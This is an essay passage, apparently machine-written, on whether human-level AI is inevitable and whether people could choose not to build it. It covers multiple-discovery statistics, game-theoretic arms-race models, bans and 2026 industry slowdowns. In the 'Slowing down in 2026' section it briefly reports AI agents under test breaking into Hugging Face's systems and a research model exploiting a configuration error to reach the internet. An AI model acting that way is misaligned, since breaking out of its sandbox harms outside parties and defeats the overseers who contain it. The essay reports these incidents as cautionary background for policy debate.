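In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that multiples could be common even if no particular discovery were inevitable. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each grabbing an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. Some men will grab the same apple, and some apples will be left on the tree. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed this chance model.

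If each possible discovery has μ finders on average, and the finders are spread at random, the chance that a given discovery has exactly *k* finders is

P(*k*) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / *k*!

Statisticians call this a Poisson distribution. When μ is 1, as with the apples, 37 per cent of possible discoveries are made by no one, 37 per cent by one person and 26 per cent by more than one. About 42 per cent of the discoveries that anyone makes are then multiples, even though people miss more than a third of the possible ones. A historian who looked only at the discoveries people had made would see many multiples and might conclude that every possible discovery was bound to be made.

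Price compared the model with Merton's cases.

| Number of independent finders | Merton's cases | Chance model, 1,000 apples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 8 | 1 |

The model fits well up to four finders and poorly after that. Kelly reports that Simonton found a similar pattern in a larger set of 1,546 cases. But a good fit among the multiples does not confirm the model's estimate that 37 per cent of discoveries have no finder, because nobody can count discoveries that no one has made. The estimate is correct only if the model also holds where there are no data.

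There are signs that the Poisson model doesn't quite hold. In a Poisson distribution, we can recover μ from any two neighbouring rows by dividing the number of cases with *k* + 1 finders by the number with *k*, and multiplying by *k* + 1. Merton's cases with two and three finders give 3 × 51/179, or 0.85. Those with three and four give 1.33, and those with four and five give 1.76. The last figure rests on only six cases, but we would expect a steady rise if some discoveries attract far more searchers than others. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached a similar result from more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as making the same discovery if each independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They agree with Merton that discoveries come from their historical setting more than from individual genius, but they found a long tail of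 discoveries with many finders, which doesn't fit the Poisson model.

Uneven attention changes how many discoveries people miss. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have 1.9 finders on average and the other half have 0.1, so the overall average is still 1. People then miss 15 per cent of the popular half and 90 per cent of the obscure half, or 53 per cent of all discoveries.

Few inventions have had as many people looking for them as human-level machine intelligence, which helps its proponents' case. If we would expect five teams to find it on average, the chance that none does is below 1 per cent. But that average depends on each team's chance of success as well as the number of teams, and we don't know that chance. The teams may also share an obstacle, since a problem too hard for one team is probably too hard for the others.

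### How often an idea has a second finder

A list of multiples shows that two people can have the same idea, but not how often they do. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to measure this, and most found low rates. Of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies about a 2.5 per cent chance that somebody else will publish a project's result first. About 0.02 per cent of successful US patent applications led to a dispute over who had made the invention first.

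Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year that someone else publishes it, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody has done so after 20 years. More promising ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of human knowledge would grow much the same without any particular researcher, but that its branches and twigs would not.

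Brian Potter found far more multiples when he looked only at important inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. The total rises to 105, or 55 per cent, if we include serious attempts that failed and descriptions that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a kind of transistor in 1926, though he almost certainly couldn't have made a working one with the materials of the time. Potter tried to leave out copies, such as the rubber process that Thomas Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, but he admits it is often hard to tell whether one inventor copied another.

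Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes a stronger claim, that almost all significant technologies were each invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. Potter's figures don't support "almost all", even on his widest definition.

We can put these rates into Price's model to see how many discoveries people would have missed.

| Discoveries | Share with more than one finder | Average number of finders this implies | Share missed |
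|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | 2.9% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Important inventions, successes and near-successes | 38% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Important inventions, including attempts and descriptions | 55% | 1.4 | 24% |

Once someone publishes a discovery, others usually stop looking for it, so a second finder has only a short time to appear. In these percentages, "missed" therefore means that nobody would have made the discovery in that short time, though somebody might still make it later. The model shows that frequent multiples are compatible with many missed inventions, but we can't use it to work out how many will never be made.

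Potter's list is also limited because it includes only things that somebody made. An equally important invention that nobody has thought of can't appear on Wikipedia, so we don't know how many such inventions are missing.

Periods when researchers could not communicate provide some evidence about missed discoveries. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The titles of papers by scientists on the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might help. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that people there had worked on such problems a great deal. Evidently, a discovery can be within reach and still not be made for decades. A delay like that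 would make a forecast for 2035 wrong but would hardly affect a forecast with no date.

### The same things in the same order

Kelly also looked at whether separate societies invent things in the same order. He used an archaeologist's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also came up with 22 of them. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, he found a correlation of 0.93 for the first three regions and 0.85 for all four.

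Part of this order could hardly have been different, since people have to master blades before they can make an axe. But pottery also came before metalworking everywhere, and Kelly sees no obvious reason why it had to. The order of inventions therefore seems constrained.

But his correlations can't show that any invention was bound to happen, because a region's order leaves out any invention the region never made. If we compared the order in which children reach milestones, but included only children who walk, talk and ride a bicycle, the orders might match closely, but we would learn nothing about how many children never ride a bicycle. Of the 53 innovations, 31 are missing from the American list. We can't count them all as missed, because the first settlers may have brought some with them and others may have left no trace.

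The wheel is a clearer case. Barnett and colleagues include it among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, but a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal. The Maya had no carts either, yet they paved long causeways, one of them over sixty miles long. The prerequisites for wheeled transport seem to have existed for centuries without anyone inventing it.

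Barnett and colleagues could answer that carts would have come eventually. Perhaps, but the Spanish brought their own, along with steel swords, guns and ocean-going ships, so we can't know. The two societies were alike, but the likeness depends on which features we compare.

Even when people make the same invention, they may make it differently. The six nuclear teams wrote their formula in different ways and stressed different parts of it. Four treated it mainly as theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to build the bomb. Kelly accepts that details like these depend on people and luck. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but not one with a carbonised bamboo filament.

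An invention is easier to call inevitable if we describe it loosely, because more designs then count as the same invention. Human-level machine intelligence is described loosely, so the history of multiple discovery might support a prediction that somebody will build it, but that history is not evidence about whether its owners will be able to control it.

### Replies to Mechanize

One reply to Barnett and colleagues is that a few people and events shape history far more than the rest, so small causes can have enormous effects. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have launched a nuclear war, in which case nobody would have trained GPT-4 in 2022.

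This is a good objection to the claim that technologies will arrive in roughly the same way whatever people choose. It is weaker against the claim that they will arrive eventually, because the survivors of a nuclear war might have rebuilt society and trained language models centuries later.

Drago calls the Mechanize view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decided in advance who would be saved. He has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that act for individual people. He accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but argues that people can still choose which of the available ones to develop first, such as a bigger shield before a bigger arrow. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, which made it cheap sooner. Drago wants people to do the same for AI that helps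 workers, before AI that replaces them becomes too cheap to compete with.

He also thinks it odd to recruit people for an outcome that is supposed to be certain. This objection fails because effort could still bring a certain outcome sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say only that they can hasten full automation. Similarly, a farmer who is sure that the snow will melt may still clear the road.

Drago has a better point about how they defend the claim. At first they say technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. Later they say people cannot stop technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. If a possible technology has not been built, they can always reply that its advantages were too small or that not enough time has passed. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand how large the advantage must be and how long to wait.

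In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much more of Barnett and colleagues' argument. He calls himself a technodeterminist, someone who believes that the way a society produces its goods largely shapes its character. Growing rice requires shared irrigation, for example, while wheat suits family farms. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must end up on the valley floor, but Keller points out that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for over a million years. The Amish have likewise kept their way of life despite strong economic pressure to change.

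Keller also argues that how something happens matters even when it is inevitable. He thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Speeding up full automation leaves people less time to prepare, and anyone who does so is responsible for that even if automation was coming anyway.

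### Replaceable, constrained or certain

There is good evidence that individual inventors are usually replaceable when many people want the invention. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. If one leading AI company closed, its rivals would probably reach the same results somewhat later, because they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. Inventors are less replaceable when nobody recognises an idea's importance in advance, because few people are looking for it.

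There is also fair evidence that the order of inventions is constrained. For example, nobody could have built an electric railway before electric motors existed. But such constraints allow many different orders, and people have some freedom to choose among them, as they did with renewable energy.

Multiple discovery does not show that any given invention is certain. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton concluded only that an invention is inevitable, or virtually so, under certain conditions. Enough investigators are clearly working on human-level machine intelligence, but nobody can yet say whether they have all the knowledge and tools they need. More than half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought a fundamental breakthrough was still missing. If a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that people will eventually obtain whatever is missing, and 99 per cent sure that somebody will then build the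 machine, she should be 89 per cent sure that it will arrive. Even if the history of invention made her certain of the last step, her estimate would rise by only one point.

Inventors can each be replaceable without all being replaceable at once. If any one of the six wartime teams had given up, another would still have found the formula, but if all six had given up and nobody had taken their place, nobody would have found it.

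## Could people choose not to build it?

Six separate teams won't all give up at once unless something persuades them all. People who call human-level machine intelligence inevitable usually say that nothing could persuade every company and government working on AI to stop, because any that did would lose to the others.

### The competition argument

A machine that could do most intellectual work would make its owner richer and better armed. Barnett and colleagues conclude that any country that chose not to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind the others. Companies reason the same way about their rivals, and often add that a rival would be less careful. So somebody might build the machine even if everybody would prefer that it not be built.

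Whether this follows depends partly on how dangerous people think the machine is. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build it. If nothing goes wrong, a country that builds it alone gains 10 and the other loses 10, while both score 0 if both build it or neither does. But if either country builds it, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. The table gives a country's average score.

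| What the two countries do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds it | 0 | 0 |
| This country alone builds it | +4.5 | −12 |
| Both build it | −5 | −20 |
| Only the other country builds it | −14.5 | −28 |

With a 5 per cent risk, each country does better by building, whether or not the other does. Building scores 4.5 instead of 0 if the other country holds back, and −5 instead of −14.5 if it builds. Both countries therefore build and score −5, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does little to prevent it, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

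With a 20 per cent risk, building alone is worse than not building. A country that expects the other to hold back will therefore hold back too. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

Mutual restraint is then stable but not guaranteed, because a country that expects its rival to build still does better by building. The lower the two countries think the risk is, the more they need to trust or inspect each other. At a 20 per cent risk, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too. At a 10 per cent risk, it has to be more than 90 per cent sure.

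People often say that if America doesn't build superintelligence, China will. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti responds by treating the situation as a stag hunt. He argues that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and that neither government wants to destroy itself. This works only if both governments are frightened enough, since one that isn't will build superintelligence regardless of what the other does. The argument is also weaker for human-level machines, which are less frightening.

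Barnett and colleagues would reject the table. They expect full automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth, so they think the world is better off if everyone builds. If they are right, there is no dilemma, and nobody has much reason to hold back.

Countries can also be wrong about their rivals. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near making one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb the following July.

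### Technologies that people have left alone

People have left some valuable technologies undeveloped despite competition. Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected examples in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. For example, group A streptococcus bacteria kill about half a million people a year, yet American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against them from the 1970s until the 2000s. Few people have seriously pursued genetic changes that children would inherit, or geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet.

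Grace notes that countries have mostly refrained from altering human genes without any treaty requiring it, although a country that went ahead might gain an advantage. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. No one has credibly claimed to have cloned a person in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep was born, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

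Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back from cloning, and that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They argue that restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. Cloning has no such substitute, but a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit. Nuclear weapons offered an immediate advantage that nothing else could match, so many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers this kind of advantage but cannot give it up.

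They also list failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs censored printers but could not stop the spread of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet and the policy collapsed within five years.

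All three of these technologies already existed, and a single smuggler or website could spread them. Copying an invention is much easier than making it for the first time, so these failures are weak evidence about whether governments could have prevented the original inventions. Even copying can take a long time. China kept the secret of silk production from the West for centuries, although anyone who learned it could have made a fortune.

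Nuclear weapons are a better example, but they offer evidence for both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. So governments can limit a powerful weapon, but the claim that a technology is inevitable requires only that someone build it. The United States built a bomb less than three years after the first chain reaction, working in secret during a world war, when few people could object.

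People can substitute for human-level machine intelligence, but Barnett and colleagues expect the machine to be far better value. They argue that a vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The machine would also be useful much sooner than cloning, because a cloned scientist needs twenty years to grow up and a program can be copied in seconds. If the machine is cheap and its owner can control it, it meets Barnett and colleagues' conditions for restraint to fail. Borretti disputes the second condition. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence would not go to people at all, in which case it offers nobody an advantage worth racing for.

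### A small and expensive industry

In *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025), Garrison Lovely argues against "effective accelerationism", a movement that claims in its manifesto that nobody can stop technological progress. Its followers treat progress as a fact of nature and even derive it from the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely replies that people build technologies because powerful forces motivate them, and he is right that people have changed such forces before. But we also need to know how they could do so with AI.

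Borretti suggests that people could choose not to build superintelligence. By his count, only two companies are really at the frontier of AI. Both are in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward. The few people who can do the work move between companies and use the same methods at about the same time. Only America and China are in the race. Nuclear weapons were much harder to contain, since even North Korea could build one. Borretti adds that rich countries already make it very difficult to build a house, so they can certainly regulate superintelligence.

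His argument makes a ban look feasible, at least for now. But to have much effect, a ban would need to cover both the United States and China. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese rivals, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If all the American companies stopped for good, Chinese ones might reach the same point about a year later, or later still if they rely on copying American work.

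The cost may also fall. Suppose training a human-level machine would at first cost $100 billion, and the cost fell by two-thirds every year. After six years it would be about $137 million, which thousands of companies could afford. An agreement would then have to restrain thousands of companies instead of a handful. Governments could slow the fall by controlling chips and research, but they would have to keep doing so.

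Finally, a government that can regulate an industry may not want to. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says that the US government under both Biden and Trump used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead.

### Slowing down in 2026

The leading companies tried restraint on a small scale in 2026, although the year began with a move away from it. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The new policy followed the competition argument. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

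In July a letter called on the industry to prepare to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced AI work if necessary. Lovely (2026) called it the industry's biggest letter yet but argued that people should stop rather than slow down. That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the incident left many people far more alarmed.

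OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September it paused again after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

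Amodei called for a general slowdown that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments. He also suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI systems, and compared it to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and that everything that would slow the work depended on other people. One expert thought an agreement might be even harder to reach than the nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

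Governments did less. The White House and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that recommends outside checks, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement limits what anyone may build.

On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop a better one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress for laws to slow the whole industry, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, as reported in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Such limits would apply only to machines more capable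 than people, so they would not prevent human-level ones.

These delays are small compared with how much the work has sped up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, a year at that speed would bring nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52). In fact, its smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

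Outsiders also can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. In a stag hunt, restraint that rivals can't observe gives them no reason to hold back. A laboratory's report summarised by Fudan University therefore proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, and only if each can verify that the others have stopped.

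The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of the competition argument, that competition prevents any company from slowing down at all. OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. But a company may be unwilling to accept a much larger disadvantage that lasts for years.

### Delaying it and preventing it

A ban can delay human-level machine intelligence for a long time, but it must last forever to prevent it. Suppose governments agree on a worldwide ban that has the same chance of collapsing each year.

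| Yearly chance of collapse | Still in force after 50 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

A ban with a 1 per cent risk of collapsing each year would last a century on average, but it would almost certainly not last a thousand years. As with the hazard of arrival, a ban has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. The risk might fall if inspectors got better or people grew used to living without the machine, but cheaper chips would raise it. If the ban did collapse, governments might restore it before anyone finished the machine.

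People who want to stop AI therefore have a much better case against "50-inevitable" than against "5,000-inevitable", in Borretti's terms. The first claim matters more for most purposes, because even a ban that failed in 2126 would have shaped the world in which everyone now alive grows old.

### The idle argument

Some people conclude that if an outcome is inevitable, there is no point in trying to change anything. The ancient Greeks called this the idle argument, and Cicero describes it in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, a doctor won't help. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless.

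The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected this conclusion, because he thought fate settles some events together. If Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic games, he is also fated to have an opponent, since nobody can wrestle alone. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover because she calls a doctor, but it doesn't follow that she would recover without one.

Likewise, someone could believe that the future is already fixed and includes human-level machines, and still think it makes sense to oppose them. Perhaps people will build the machines only because too few others will object. Whether the future is fixed and whether opposition would work are separate questions.

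The same mistake is possible with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will seriously try to ban the machine. If they try, she gives it a 50 per cent chance of being built anyway, and if they don't, she is sure somebody will build it. Her overall forecast is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 100, or 95 per cent. Another forecaster gives 95 per cent whether or not governments try, but only he believes that the machine will arrive almost regardless of what people choose. The first forecaster thinks an attempted ban would halve the chance, and she expects the machine mainly because she doesn't expect governments to attempt one.

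### Predictions that help to come true

Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discoveries, also introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He meant a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan thinks something similar is happening with AGI. Investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies where they expect it to happen, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, so the future comes to resemble the prediction.

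Belief alone can cause a bank run, but building a machine also requires a method that works. Investors have funded many perpetual-motion machines, none of which worked. Suppose the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 would be 20 per cent if nobody expected it and 80 per cent if everyone were certain of it, rising evenly in between. Universal certainty would make the machine four times as likely, but people would still be wrong to be certain. The only forecast that would remain correct after everyone accepted it is 50 per cent, because 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50.

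Belief has more effect on whether people hold back. In the stag hunt with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each country holds back if it thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose both put that chance at 60 per cent, and then years of speeches about inevitability lower it to 30. Neither country has changed its mind about the danger, but both now build the machine, and each is right to expect the other to build only because both expect it.

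Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes an essay in which Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief". But according to Zvi, the same essay says that others will go ahead with powerful AI regardless. That belief could also fulfil itself if every company holds it about the others.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will work harder at it. Many people who work on AI carry on for a similar reason.

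The reasoning is sound only if somebody else is ready to do the work, about as soon and no more safely. Williams wrote George's case to meet these conditions. In real life, suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of replacing a researcher who leaves, and that her replacement would achieve 95 per cent as much. On average the company loses 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or about 15 per cent, of what she would have done. Her departure therefore has a small effect, which may be considerably larger if Borretti is right about how few people can do this work.

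Someone who keeps building must also not be causing others to build faster. Amodei founded Anthropic partly in the hope that a careful company could lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best for a company in the lead, but admits in *Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic gets its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its safety standards, which he considers far too low.

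The argument that a rival would build it anyway becomes circular if everybody relies on it. Two companies may each continue because they expect the other to. Both may be right, and both might still stop if they could agree to stop together. They would need someone to enforce the agreement if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt each would only need enough confidence that the other was keeping to it.

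Even if all the conditions hold, they show only that refusing would change very little. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A burglar, for example, isn't excused because someone else would have robbed the house.

### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Several critics argue that talk of inevitability serves the companies building AI. The AI Now Institute says that the promise of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability". In its view, companies use the promise to attract investment, and governments use it as an excuse to ignore the harm that AI already does. O'Sullivan notes that since the middle of the twentieth century, people have been predicting that human-level AI would arrive within a couple of decades. Such a date is close enough to justify huge investments but far enough away that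 nobody has to answer for the prediction yet. He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check such promises now, so they can keep attracting money for years, whereas ordinary hype about a new product lasts only until customers try it. The vagueness also makes disappointment easier to survive, because a company that promises AGI can redefine AGI, while a company that promises a new kind of insulin fails if the insulin doesn't work.

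In ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits advises readers to notice who claims that AI is inevitable and why. He compares AI to smartphones, which many people regarded as a fact of life until American schools began to ban them. But that example is about how people use a technology that still exists.

These critics may be right about the motives, but a motive doesn't make a claim false. Tobacco companies had an interest in saying that smoking was safe, and seat belt makers had an interest in saying that seat belts save lives. Only the second claim was true, and people had to study smokers and car crashes to find that out.

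If someone has a motive to call AGI inevitable, we learn less from the fact that they said so. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI company would call AGI inevitable if it were, and an 80 per cent chance if it were not. By Bayes' rule, a listener who started at 50 per cent should move only to 53 per cent after hearing the company's claim. The company's motive gives her no reason to go below 50 per cent.

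Critics have also found a selfish motive for the companies' calls for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether these calls are a "strategic retreat". Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's prospectus described its delay as a risk to investors, but that after going public the company presented it as proof of its leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. If self-interest can explain both the claim that nobody can stop AI and the call to slow it down, we can't use it to judge which is right.

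A speaker's motives matter most when we have to take their word for something, such as how close a company is to AGI or whether it has paused. The competition argument does not depend on anybody's word. Anyone can ask how much a country would gain by building the machine alone, how great the danger is, and whether its rivals could tell if it cheated.

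## What proponents and sceptics disagree about today

Sceptics about human-level machine intelligence disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with its proponents. Some think nobody can ever build it, while others think only that language models will never reach it. Still others expect it around 2050, and are called sceptics only because other people expect it next year.

### Strong and weak positions

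Fisher and Severini ask whether AI will transform society. They call people who expect it to "transformationalists" and people who don't "skeptics", and they divide each camp into a strong and a weak version.

| Position | What its holders think | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong proponent | AI will certainly transform society | Vinge in 1983, Kurzweil, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft |
| Weak proponent | It probably will, if technology keeps advancing and such machines are feasible | Bostrom |
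| Weak sceptic | Long-range forecasts are worth making, but the proponents have got theirs wrong | Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

Kurzweil is certain that human-level machine intelligence will come. Boden, who wrote a short introduction to AI in 2018, thought that so many obstacles remained that people should concentrate on shorter-term forecasts. She did not claim that it would never come, so anyone who agrees with her has to give up certainty in either direction.

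Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions:

- Can people build an intelligence that is not biological, and would they recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady rate or slow down?

They think the answer to the last question depends on whether people find new ideas faster than they run into new bottlenecks. They cite a 2020 study suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, maintaining the same pace of progress would take eight times as much research effort after 39 years. A proponent can accept this figure and reply that AI systems will do the extra research.

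### How much of the dispute is philosophical

Fisher and Severini argue that nobody can settle these questions scientifically, so the dispute is more philosophical than technical. They mention that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed". But Hinton was explaining why people disagree about whether AI is dangerous, not about whether it will reach human level.

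Evidence gathered since they wrote, in January 2025, bears on at least one of their questions. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge language models' performance on more than 6,000 written tasks based on a US government catalogue of jobs. They found that AI mostly improves steadily at many kinds of task rather than abruptly at a few. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed at most written tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030, at a minimally acceptable standard.

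That forecast depends on how one extends the trend. A straight line through 60 and 70 per cent would pass 100 per cent before mid-2030, which is impossible. If the odds of success instead keep growing by the same factor, they rise from 2.3 to 1 in 2025 to about 12.5 to 1 by mid-2030, a success rate of 93 per cent. Proponents and sceptics can accept the same measurements and still disagree about how the trend will continue, or about how much of a job consists of written tasks.

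Some of that disagreement can be tested too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. Anyone can check such predictions a year later. But people who agree about future benchmark scores may still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil of Mechanize does, and a crucial reason is that Erdil puts less weight on benchmark scores as evidence of progress towards it.

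Experts have also disagreed about what AI will achieve in mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi, in *AI #196*, says that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

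If the proof stands and counts as AI solving the problem, the experts who forecast 81 per cent gave this result 2.7 times the probability that those who forecast 30 per cent did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the first more. A forecaster who gave 30 per cent might object that the proof does not count because a human mathematician took part.

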